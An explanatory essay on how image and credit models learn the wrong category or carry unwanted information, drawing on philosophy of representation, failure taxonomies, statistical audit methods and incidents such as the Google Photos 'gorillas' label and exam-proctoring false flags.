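A model can also have both failures at once. The pneumonia networks learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, which nobody had asked for, and used it as a shortcut. Balancing disease rates across hospitals removed the advantage of using that information, but may not have removed the information from the representation. Restricting access to the representation would keep the hospital private but would not change the diagnoses.

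A detector that relies on bright skin has a single fault that produces two kinds of error. For example, it might accept anything in the middle of a photograph as a person if its brightness is above 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If pale faces and pale mannequins measure 65 to 90, and darker faces measure 25 to 55, the detector misses darker-skinned people and accepts pale mannequins.

Designers who noticed only the people the detector missed might add photographs of darker-skinned people. If all the training photographs without faces were night scenes with a brightness below 20, training could lower the cut-off to 22. The detector would then find everyone, but it would also accept cardboard boxes and wooden doors as faces. If the designers also added photographs of mannequins, boxes and doors labelled "no face", no brightness cut-off would work, and the detector would have to learn another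 cue.

Designers are more likely to collect both kinds of photograph if they know that one rule causes both errors. They can test this by changing the photographs' brightness. If brightening a missed face makes the detector find it, and darkening a mannequin stops the false alarm, brightness is probably responsible for both errors. The errors remain distinct, since no photograph can be in both $F \setminus G$ and $G \setminus F$.

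### Fodor's disjunction problem

So far, we have judged the detector's errors by what its designers wanted, which was to detect human faces. Suppose someone who doesn't know its purpose sees that it fires on people and dogs. It could be a human face detector that mistakes dogs for people, or a detector of "human or dog faces" that is working correctly.

Philosophers have debated the same problem about minds. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with an example based on Jerry Fodor's work. Seeing a dog causes a certain brain state, and so does seeing a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and a person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a disjunction, an "either this or that". Causation alone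 also doesn't single out the dog from the rest of the causal chain, which includes the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina.

The earlier invented test of a face detector on 2,000 photographs gives different results depending on the category used to score it:

| Category used for scoring | Errors | Accuracy | Where the errors concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 103 of 2,000 | 94.85% | Animals and dim light |
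| Human or animal faces | 63 of 2,000 | 96.85% | Dim light |
| Human faces, with animals left out of the test | 58 of 1,950 | 97.0% | Dim light |
| Whatever the detector accepts | 0 of 2,000 | 100% | Nowhere |

The detector's outputs are the same in every row. In the last row, the content is whatever triggers the detector, so error is impossible. If detectors can make mistakes, a theory that defines content this way can't be right.

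The disjunction problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of a dog when asked what kind of animal is named Fido. The question causes the thought, but the thought is about a dog, not the question.

One way to explain how a network can be mistaken is to compare it with the algorithm it most nearly implements. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost implements an algorithm for judging whether two shapes are the same. If the network departs from the algorithm and labels two different shapes as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them. This method works well when departures are rare. But the invented detector accepted 90% of animal faces, so "human or animal face" matches its behaviour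 better than "human face". By this method, the more consistently a detector accepts dogs, the weaker the case for calling that a mistake.

### Replies that appeal to function or history

Fodor published his own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it if horses didn't. The state therefore means "dog", and its response to horses is an error.

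This reply works less well for a detector that responds to both people and dogs through the same loose pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. Disabling the pattern would stop both responses, but neither response depends on the other, so asymmetric dependence gives no reason to treat human faces as the content and dogs as the error.

According to teleosemantics, a group of theories associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. The state gets this function from its history, such as the evolution of the animal that has it. A brain state that evolved to help animals respond to dogs represents dogs even when a horse triggers it.

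Millikan also distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this distinction to monkeys that call to one another. The content of a call depends on the circumstances in which the responding monkeys' behaviour would help them survive. In a camera, the detector is the producer and the autofocus is the consumer. If the autofocus is there to keep people sharp, a box around a dog is an error, but the same box would be correct in a pet camera whose detector had identical parameters.

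A standard objection to theories based on history is the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no evolutionary past, so on the classical theories its brain states represent nothing, even though it behaves just like the original. Trained networks have no evolutionary past either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer, that functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution. On this view, Swampman's states would start to represent things once he had learned from feedback, and a trained network's states can represent things for the same reason.

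But training history can't settle the case of the dog if the training set contained only people and landscapes. The detector's loss would have been equally low whether it was learning to indicate human faces or faces in general. When the training data don't determine which rule a system learned, they don't determine its function either, though something else, such as the designers' purpose, may narrow it down.

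Correlations inside the network can't settle it either. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models contain more chance correlations between their activations and any given property, and recommend studying what the rest of the network does with a state.

Philosophers don't agree on whether anyone has solved the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, recounts a conversation in which three philosophers called the effort a failure, though the blogger thought the effort had made important progress. On a more sceptical view, the question doesn't arise for networks. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that there is no good reason to believe these models encode fine-grained content about their targets, since every unit in a distributed representation contributes to every content.

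### The loan example

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that flags some loan applicants as high risk. Suppose SmartCredit is poor at judging bitcoin speculators and often flags safe ones. Its flag could mean "high risk" or "bitcoin speculator, or high-risk non-speculator". When it flags a speculator who would repay, the flag is wrong on the first reading but correct on the second.

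Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are speculators. SmartCredit flags all 100, although only 40 of them are high risk, and it judges the other 900 applicants correctly. The output is wrong about 60 people if it means "high risk", and about nobody if it has the longer meaning. The bank refuses those 60 people in either case.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that the content might depend on the formula that scored SmartCredit in training. The Brier score squares the gap between the estimated probability and the truth, while log-loss takes a logarithm. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2% but the log-loss penalty rises by 50%. Log-loss therefore pushes the network harder to avoid extreme errors, which in this story mostly concern speculators. Cappelen and Dever then suppose that the Brier score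 would fix the content as "high risk" and log-loss would fix it as the longer property. They don't derive this last step, so the example shows only how a technical choice could affect content.

They propose choosing the theory that gives the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. The choice then depends partly on the applicants. If many are speculators, the longer reading, "high risk or a speculator", makes more of SmartCredit's outputs true, but if few are, "high risk" may give the bank more information. The choice also depends on how the bank uses the output. Being high risk is a good reason to refuse Lucie, but being "high risk or a speculator" is not. This matters less if the bank's records show that Lucie doesn't speculate, because the bank can then infer from the longer reading that she is high risk.

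How the output is interpreted also affects how to fix the problem. If the output means "high risk", the bank needs to retrain SmartCredit to judge speculators better. If it has the longer meaning, SmartCredit is working and the bank is misusing it, so the bank could rename the output and assess speculators separately. Likewise, the makers of a face detector that responds to dogs can retrain it or sell it as a detector of human and animal faces.

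### When the designers' intent is vague or disputed

A designer's private intention can't settle by itself what a system's output means. Cappelen and Dever test this with a stop sign detector that signals by blinking a red light. Suppose its programmer privately decides that the light means a giraffe is present but doesn't change the code. It seems absurd that this decision would turn the device into a very bad giraffe detector.

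Labels are also an uncertain record of intent. In another of their cases, a programmer named Pat wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the content is the property that the labelled cases share, SmartCredit may have learned "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If the content is the property Pat meant to mark, SmartCredit has still learned "high risk". But if Pat makes up extra borrowers to enlarge the training set, there is no fact about whether they would have repaid, and SmartCredit may then have learned "someone Pat thinks would be high risk".

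The designers' category may even be worse than the one the model learns. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It may have become better than doctors at finding cancer, started tracking a more useful medical category, or drifted to something worthless. Comparing its results with the original labels can't distinguish these outcomes, because all three produce disagreement.

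For practical purposes, designers can judge a detector without knowing what it represents. They need an intended category $F$ to judge it against, and they can choose $F$ to suit the detector's purpose. If nobody has decided whether some cases, such as statues, belong in $F$, designers can leave those cases out of the score until somebody does.

The table above shows that dim light remains a problem whether the designers count animals as errors, count them as successes or leave them out. Their decision about animals affects only whether the detector is found to have learned the wrong category. They should record that decision before they test. Otherwise they could redefine $F$ to match whatever the detector does.

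Some people would stop asking what an output means and treat it only as evidence. On this view, a blinking light is a reason to expect a stop sign. Cappelen and Dever object that nobody is entitled to assume the detector is reliable, because it may have learned a shortcut that a few strips of coloured tape on a sign could expose. But people who believe the light means "stop sign" aren't entitled to assume the detector is reliable either.

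### Classifications by cause, attacker and incident

The three-way division sorts failures by how a finished model differs from what its designers wanted. Other schemes sort them by what people did wrong, whether somebody attacked the system, or what can be learned from news reports.

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) lists 28 causes of failure in a system's inputs, processing and outputs. An error of omission is failing to do something that should have been done, and an error of commission is doing something that should not have been done. Both terms refer to errors in the design, development and deployment of the system, not to errors in the model's answers, such as missed faces and false alarms.

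For instance, a ten-year-old boy could unlock his mother's iPhone X with his own face after she had registered hers indoors at night, but not after she registered under different lighting. Dim light can therefore make a system accept the wrong person as well as miss the right one. Accepting the wrong face is a false alarm, but Chanda and Banerjee count this case as an error of omission because the designers hadn't allowed for the variation in lighting. Conversely, they count a deficient sensor as an error of commission, although it could cause a detector to miss faces.

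Their scheme also covers failures that have little to do with the learned category. In Las Vegas, a driverless shuttle detected a reversing truck and stopped for it, but left too little room and didn't sound its horn, and the truck's wheel clipped it. The operator on board could have sounded the horn with the manual controller, but company policy kept the controller locked in a storage compartment. Comparing $F$ and $G$ for the shuttle's truck detector would miss these failures. Chanda and Banerjee admit that their categories aren't "airtight", since design and implementation affect each other.

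*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, separates intentional from unintentional failures. "Intentional" refers to an attacker's aims, not the designers'. The catalogue lists 11 kinds of attack and 6 kinds of unintended failure, so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers can use the same terms. It also records whether each attack requires breaking through ordinary access controls. Seven of the 11 don't, because the attacker only sends inputs to the system or contaminates its training data.

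The same weakness can cause both unintentional and intentional failures. If a detector misses a person at dusk, the failure is unintentional, but if a burglar switches off the lights to avoid detection, it is intentional. The distinction matters because an attacker can search for failures. Suppose a detector fails on one input in 1,000. An ordinary user will seldom notice, but an attacker who tries 5,000 independent variations has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

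Deliberate attacks seem to be a minority of reported cases. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) examined the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found some malicious intent in eight. The figures are old, and successful attacks may be less likely to become public.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, classify failures on a finer scale of intent, as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. They also grade how preventable each failure was and record the stage of development at which it arose. For example, a Chinese traffic system publicly shamed a woman as a jaywalker after detecting her photograph on the side of a bus. They class this failure as negligent, preventable with great difficulty, and introduced during development. In the three-way division it would be a wrong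 category, a label that doesn't indicate how hard the failure was to avoid. Scott and Yampolskiy accept that such grades are partly subjective. Their list also includes some systems that did exactly what their makers intended.

The AI Incident Database itself uses a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, or GMF, for incidents where outsiders can't inspect the model. Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe how annotators use it:

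1. Identify the system's goal, which news reports usually mention.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use them and expert knowledge to infer how the system probably works.
3. Infer the likely technical causes in the same way.
4. Mark each label "known" or "potential", and link it to passages in the reports.

An incident can have several causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure" as a known cause in 68 incidents, "unsafe exposure or access" in 47 and "distributional bias" in 39. These counts depend on which incidents reached the news and which annotators have labelled, so they are not failure rates.

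Pittaras and McGregor work through the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators inferred, partly from earlier translation incidents, that limited training data and distributional bias were causes. But one incident isn't enough to tell whether the software regularly mistranslated Arabic greetings or made a stray error. Finding out would require running it on many more greetings.

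## Testing a model for all three failures

You can't tell from one news report of a bad translation whether the software fails regularly, but designers who have the model can test it on as many cases as they like. For the face detector, a full audit covers cases just outside the intended category, subsets within it, and the representation. A good result on one of these is little evidence about the other two.

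### Eight questions to answer before training

Enni and Assent recommend that developers write down how they expect a model to behave before training it. They compare this with preregistration, in which scientists record the design of an experiment before running it. Their method has eight questions, and the table gives possible answers for the face detector.

| Design choice | Question | Possible answer |
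|---|---|---|
| High-level objective | What should the model achieve? | Find human faces in any light, so that a camera can focus on them |
| Training data | What are good examples of the desired behaviour? | Faces of all ages and skin types, indoors and outdoors, in bright and dim light, plus animals and empty scenes labelled "no face" |
| Data representation | Which features are relevant, and which are not? | The relative positions of pixels matter, but left-right orientation doesn't |
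| Model type | Which patterns should the model use, and how complex are they? | Arrangements of facial features, which a convolutional network can build up from edges |
| Optimisation objective | How will developers compare competing models? | By average loss, with extra weight on dim faces |
| Learning algorithm | How will the search for a model proceed? | By gradient descent, from several random seeds |
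| Output | How should the model present its answer? | As a box around each face that scores at least 0.5 |
| Performance evaluation | How will developers measure performance in actual use? | By recall and false alarms in each slice, on photographs from customers' cameras |

Several of these answers are predictions that an auditor can check. For example, if orientation doesn't matter, mirroring a photograph should not change the detector's output. Such expectations can be wrong. Enni and Assent mention that people assumed convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects by increasingly complex shapes, until experiments showed that the networks were biased towards texture.

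A written record also helps to separate design faults from implementation faults. If the training data has no outdoor faces, the record can show whether the designers never planned to collect them or collected them but a program failed to load the files. However, Enni and Assent don't test whether teams that use the method catch more faults.

The designers should also set pass marks at this stage, such as 95% recall in every lighting condition. If they wait until they see the results, they may be tempted to choose a mark the detector has already reached.

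### Choosing near misses and slices

To test for a wrong category, the auditor needs photographs that fall just outside it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a useful starting list in *GH-ESD*. They pooled the errors that several detection models made on more than 12,000 images, and three computer vision researchers sorted the errors into recurring kinds. The false alarms included statues and other artistic faces, faces on screens or in mirrors, and objects that resemble faces. The missed faces included babies' faces and faces that were blurry, tilted or partly hidden.

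The auditor should report a false alarm rate for each kind of near miss and a recall for each subset of real faces. The experts' list has no category for dim light, so the auditor has to add one based on knowledge of how people will use the camera.

### How many photographs are enough

The invented detector found 60 of 100 dim faces. If $\hat p$ is the share found and $n$ the number of photographs, an approximate 95% interval for the true recall is

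$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which gives 60% plus or minus 9.6 points. The range given earlier, about 50% to 69%, comes from a slightly more accurate formula, the Wilson interval. To find the number of photographs needed for a margin of $m$, the auditor can turn the first formula round:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m^2}$$

If recall is 60%, measuring it to within 5 points takes about 370 photographs of dim faces, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,200. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many photographs.

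The first formula breaks down when the detector makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, the auditor can ask how high the miss rate $p$ could be and still have a 5% chance of producing no misses in $n$ cases:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, cameras that photograph a million faces a day would miss 10,000 of them. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

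These calculations treat every photograph as independent. Suppose the 100 dim photographs show only 20 people, five times each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The photographs then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones ($100/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$), and the interval widens to about 43% to 75%. Photographing more people is therefore usually better than taking more photographs of the same people.

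### Why crossed slices exhaust a test set

A detector might do well on average both in dim light and on older people, but badly on older people in dim light. Broad slices can hide such differences. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails on blond men, a slice that may contain separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks.

Suppose the auditor crosses two lighting conditions with six skin types and four age bands, which makes 48 groups. The invented test set has only 100 dim faces, so each of the 24 dim groups would contain about four. Even if the detector found all four faces in a group, its miss rate for that group could be as high as 53%.

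The auditor would need about 370 faces in each group, or nearly 18,000 in total, to estimate a recall of 60% with a margin of error of 5 points. If only a tenth of the available photographs are dim, the auditor would need about 89,000 faces to fill the dim groups, even if skin types and ages were evenly spread. Adding sex as a fourth factor would double both totals.

Testing more groups also produces more false discoveries. If each of 48 independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging a difference that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false flag is about 91%. An auditor can limit this by choosing a few combinations in advance, such as dim light with darker skin, and collecting extra photographs for them. The auditor should treat a poor result for any other group as only a suspicion until they have tested that group on new photographs.

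### Probing the representation with a control task

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to check how much of a probe's score comes from memorising by the probe itself. The auditor replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. As Barez and colleagues define it,

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real attribute} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

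The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs in the data. In language research, each distinct word gets a random part of speech. For faces, the auditor could give each person a random letter, A or B, and use it for all their photographs. A new random letter for every photograph would be useless, because no probe could predict the letters for new photographs, so the control accuracy would always be about 50%.

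Suppose a linear probe scores 85% on gender and 55% on the letters, while a larger probe scores 88% and 80%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 30 points and the larger one only 8, so the linear probe gives better evidence that the representation encodes gender, despite its lower gender score. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in language, where linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones and about as accurate on parts of speech.

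The check assumes that the representation doesn't help with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

The assumption is especially doubtful for faces. If the representation identifies individuals, a probe can learn each person's letter, and selectivity will be low even if gender is easy to read. Low selectivity could therefore indicate a worse privacy problem. The auditor should also test the probe's gender predictions on people who were not in its training photographs, so that it cannot succeed by recognising individuals.

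### Changing one factor at a time

Dim photographs often differ from bright ones in other ways, such as where they were taken and the ages of the people in them. A counterfactual test removes those differences by comparing two versions of the same photograph that differ only in the factor being tested.

Pairing also makes better use of a small test set. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 faces in the original photographs and 82 after darkening. If the two sets of photographs were unrelated, that difference would not be convincing (p ≈ 0.10). But with paired photographs, we can count how many faces the detector lost and gained after darkening. Suppose it lost nine and gained one. If darkening had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

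Edited images can be misleading. Real darkness lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, but dividing every pixel by 100 in software leaves it unchanged, apart from rounding, so the edited image is easier to read than a real photograph taken at dusk. The auditor can add realistic noise or, better, photograph the same people with the lights on and off.

An image generator may also change more than the auditor asked for. If it makes a person look older, it might also add glasses or alter the background. Editing can leave traces, such as blurred edges, that may affect the detector's output. As one control, the auditor can run the same tool without changing the factor being tested, for example by replacing one indoor background with another. If the detector's output still changes, the editing itself may be responsible.

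*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. A language-model agent guesses which attribute a vision model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises the guess if the model's scores don't fit. The agent reported that a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that the image model CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

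To measure the agent's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies. The agent's descriptions predicted those models' behaviour better than those from three simpler methods. The agent did less well on dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds mainly to men. The researchers suggest that the agent's expectations limit its guesses. They also warn that poor generated images can limit the agent on rare subjects.

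Changing one factor at a time can miss a cue when another cue is sufficient by itself. Suppose a detector fires if it finds either a face or an indoor scene, and an auditor starts with a photograph of a person indoors. The detector still fires if the auditor moves the person outdoors, or keeps the indoor scene and removes the person. From either test alone, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the removed cue doesn't matter. The detector stops firing only when both cues are removed, so an audit should include all four combinations of two suspected cues.

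Li and colleagues tested the agent on ten more models that each depended on two attributes. The agent identified both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that needed just one. The researchers think it tends to stop once it has found one attribute. With only five models of each kind, the success rates are very uncertain, and a 95% interval for the four-in-five rate is about 38% to 96%.

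### Whether attribution maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut

An attribution map colours each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to the model's answer. For a face detector that relies on indoor backgrounds, the map might highlight the wallpaper. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these maps help people detect a shortcut they don't already suspect.

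The researchers trained models on images in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut only if adding the mark to images of other classes switched its answer more than 85% of the time. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

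| What people saw besides the answers | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw maps rated the shortcut model one point lower than people who saw only the answers, but their rating of 3 was still in the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the model only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how strongly a concept such as "stripes" affects the answer. Somebody has to name each concept first, so people can't use the scores to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

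Maps can also suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Only the networks from the first condition learned the watermark as a shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal.

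All five mapping methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, but whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

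Maps also can't highlight a cause that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a small patch added to the training images. When it misclassified a sheep without the patch, the map highlighted the sheep. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) note that models can predict sex from chest X-rays and brain scans in which people see no sign of it, so inspecting a map by eye may not help.

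Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable evidence in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a classifier to tell from a map whether it came from a model with a shortcut. On simple drawn shapes it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut, so the maps do contain information about shortcuts, although people often couldn't see the difference. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut and 70 without it, and an auditor who had those models would already know what to look for.

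Summarising saliency maps over many images may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that such summaries revealed a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy. An auditor can use maps to identify cues the model may rely on, but should then test each cue by removing it and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Searching for failures automatically

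Besides the list of common errors, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that proposes and tests possible failures in four steps:

1. A language model lists conditions in which a detector might fail, such as "baby faces".
2. A vision-language model describes regions of the test images, and a language model turns recurring details into further proposals.
3. The vision-language model rates how well each region fits each proposal.
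4. The program keeps a proposal if the detector's error rate rises as the fit improves.

The researchers tested the method on 21 kinds of failure that the three experts had defined. For each kind, they took the ten regions that best fitted the closest proposal. On average 73% of these belonged to the failure in question, compared with 63% for the best rival. The results for faces varied widely:

| Kind of failure | Share of the top ten that were correct |
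|---|---|
| Baby faces missed | 100% |
| Statues and other artistic faces accepted | 100% |
| Partly hidden faces missed | 80% |
| Tilted faces missed | 80% |
| Faces on screens or in mirrors accepted | 70% |
| Blurry faces missed | 50% |
| Face-like objects accepted | 40% |

The method produced 102 failure descriptions. A language model classified 74% of them as matching one of the experts' 21 kinds of failure, and these matches covered 90% of the kinds. The rival method produced 3,666 descriptions, of which 36% matched, so a person checking its output would have far more to read.

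This test was easier than a search for unknown failures because the researchers replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers. Almost every remaining error was of a kind the experts had already noticed, so the hit rate doesn't measure how well the method would find a failure they had missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a search can overlook failures that are rare in the test images. If the collection contains few dim faces, a better search program won't make up for the missing photographs.

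### How one repair can cause another failure

Hard negatives can lower recall. In the earlier example, clear human faces scored 8 to 10 for how face-like they were, and animal faces scored 5 to 7. Suppose the scores of dim human faces are spread evenly between 5 and 8 because these faces have less visible detail. A detector with a cut-off of 5 finds all the dim faces but also accepts nearly every animal. If the designers add animal photographs labelled "no face" and training moves the cut-off to 7.5, the detector rejects the animals but misses five-sixths of the dim faces.

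If dim faces were added at the same time, that cut-off would cause errors that training penalizes, so the detector would have to learn another feature that separates people from animals. The numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. An auditor who tested only animals after the repair would count the repair as a success.

Clark and colleagues' results show that removing a shortcut can involve a trade-off. Networks trained with the watermark evenly spread had an AUC of 0.89 on images where it no longer predicted the animal, compared with 0.79 for the networks that had learned the shortcut. On images where the watermark still predicted the animal, their AUC was also 0.89, compared with 0.92 for the shortcut networks. Whether the repair looks worthwhile therefore depends on which images the auditor uses.

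Erasing a sensitive attribute can harm a group's results. In an experiment by He and colleagues, erasing the chest tube attribute made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. An auditor who measured only how well a linear probe could still detect the tube would have missed this.

Closing gaps between groups creates a privacy problem, because designers need labels for each person's skin type and age to measure recall by group or to train for the worst group. The crossed test described above would require sensitive records on nearly 18,000 people if each face belonged to a different person. Deleting the labels after the audit would protect those people, but then nobody could repeat the audit after the next repair. One compromise is to store the labels separately from the training data, restrict access to them, and use only photographs of people who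 agreed to this purpose.

Papers often report a repair's results only for the problem it was meant to fix. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector with extra attention to bicycles partly hidden by a person. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The extra attention may not explain the whole difference, because the repaired version was also trained with a learning rate five times as high. The results cover only bicycles, so the repair's effect on people or cars is unknown.

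After each repair, the auditor should repeat every test, preferably on several copies trained from different seeds, since copies with the same ordinary score can differ on stress tests. The final check should use new photographs, because the best score among many repairs tends to be too high. Suppose the designers try 20 repairs, none of which changes the true recall of 60%, and score each on a separate set of 100 dim faces. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. Using the same 100 faces for every repair makes the scores more alike, so the best score will tend to be too high by a smaller amount.

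## How these failures harm people and who answers for them

A model's error harms someone only when the model produces an output about a real person, a human or a program acts on that output, and the person cannot correct the error in time. A missed face in a test set therefore harms nobody. A photographer whose camera fails to focus on a face can see the blur and retake the picture. But when exam-monitoring software misses a student's face, it may report her for leaving her desk, and she may not find out until her instructor accuses her of cheating.

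Some people lose a service or an opportunity, such as the chance to sit an exam. Others are given a demeaning label, which is harmful in itself. Still others lose their privacy, in which case a correct output can do more damage than a wrong one.

### Google Photos and the "gorillas" folder

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder labelled "gorillas" in Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show. The folder held more than 80 photographs of a Black friend at a concert, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2024). The app had learned a category for "gorilla" that included some Black people. The label was demeaning because it echoed centuries of racist tropes, as The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) explains, although nobody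 lost a service.

Counting errors would not capture that history. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that a Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, said at the time that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. The usual training loss treats these two mistakes alike because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the right label. Designers who consider one mistake worse have to build that into the loss themselves, for example by adding an extra penalty when a photograph of a person scores high on "gorilla".

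Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training collection had too few photographs of Black people. If they are right, the system's category for gorillas was wrong because the system had learned too little about people. They also said that Google hadn't asked enough employees to test the feature before its release.

Zunger replied to Alciné's complaint within about two hours, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) recounts that Google removed the label and promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. By 2018 Google was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", a spokesperson confirmed in a Wired report copied in the AI Incident Database. When The New York Times searched a test collection of 44 images in 2023,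 Google Photos found none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in it, and Apple's app did much the same.

Blocking the label made the app miss every gorilla, a nearly harmless failure in place of a harmful one. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported the block because people rarely need to label a gorilla. But while the label is blocked, outsiders cannot tell whether the underlying model has improved. The 2023 test may also be out of date, since *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) describes a search tool in the app that uses Google's Gemini models.

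Collecting the missing data can also harm people. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned people in the dataset for a face recognition feature on Android phones. The contractors it hired to scan faces reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

### False flags in exam monitoring

Exam-monitoring software watches students through their webcams and looks for signs of cheating. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a study at the University of Louisville, examined a widely used product called Respondus Monitor. The study describes how a missed face can lead to an accusation:

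1. The software flags unusual events, such as a missing face, a second person or a lost internet connection.
2. It combines the flags into a priority score of low, medium or high.
3. It puts the high-priority recordings at the top of the instructor's report.
4. The instructor watches the flagged parts and decides whether the student cheated.

A small miss rate can produce many false flags because the software checks for a face repeatedly. If it misses a student's face with probability $r$ on each of 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false flag is

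$$1-(1-r)^{20}$$

| | 1% miss rate | 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false flags | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 88% |
| Chance of at least three | 0.1% | 32% |

The last row shows what happens if the instructor reviews only students with three or more flags. Both groups get fewer false reviews, but the ratio of the second group's risk to the first's rises from about 5 to more than 300. A rule meant to protect honest students can therefore widen the relative gap between the two groups.

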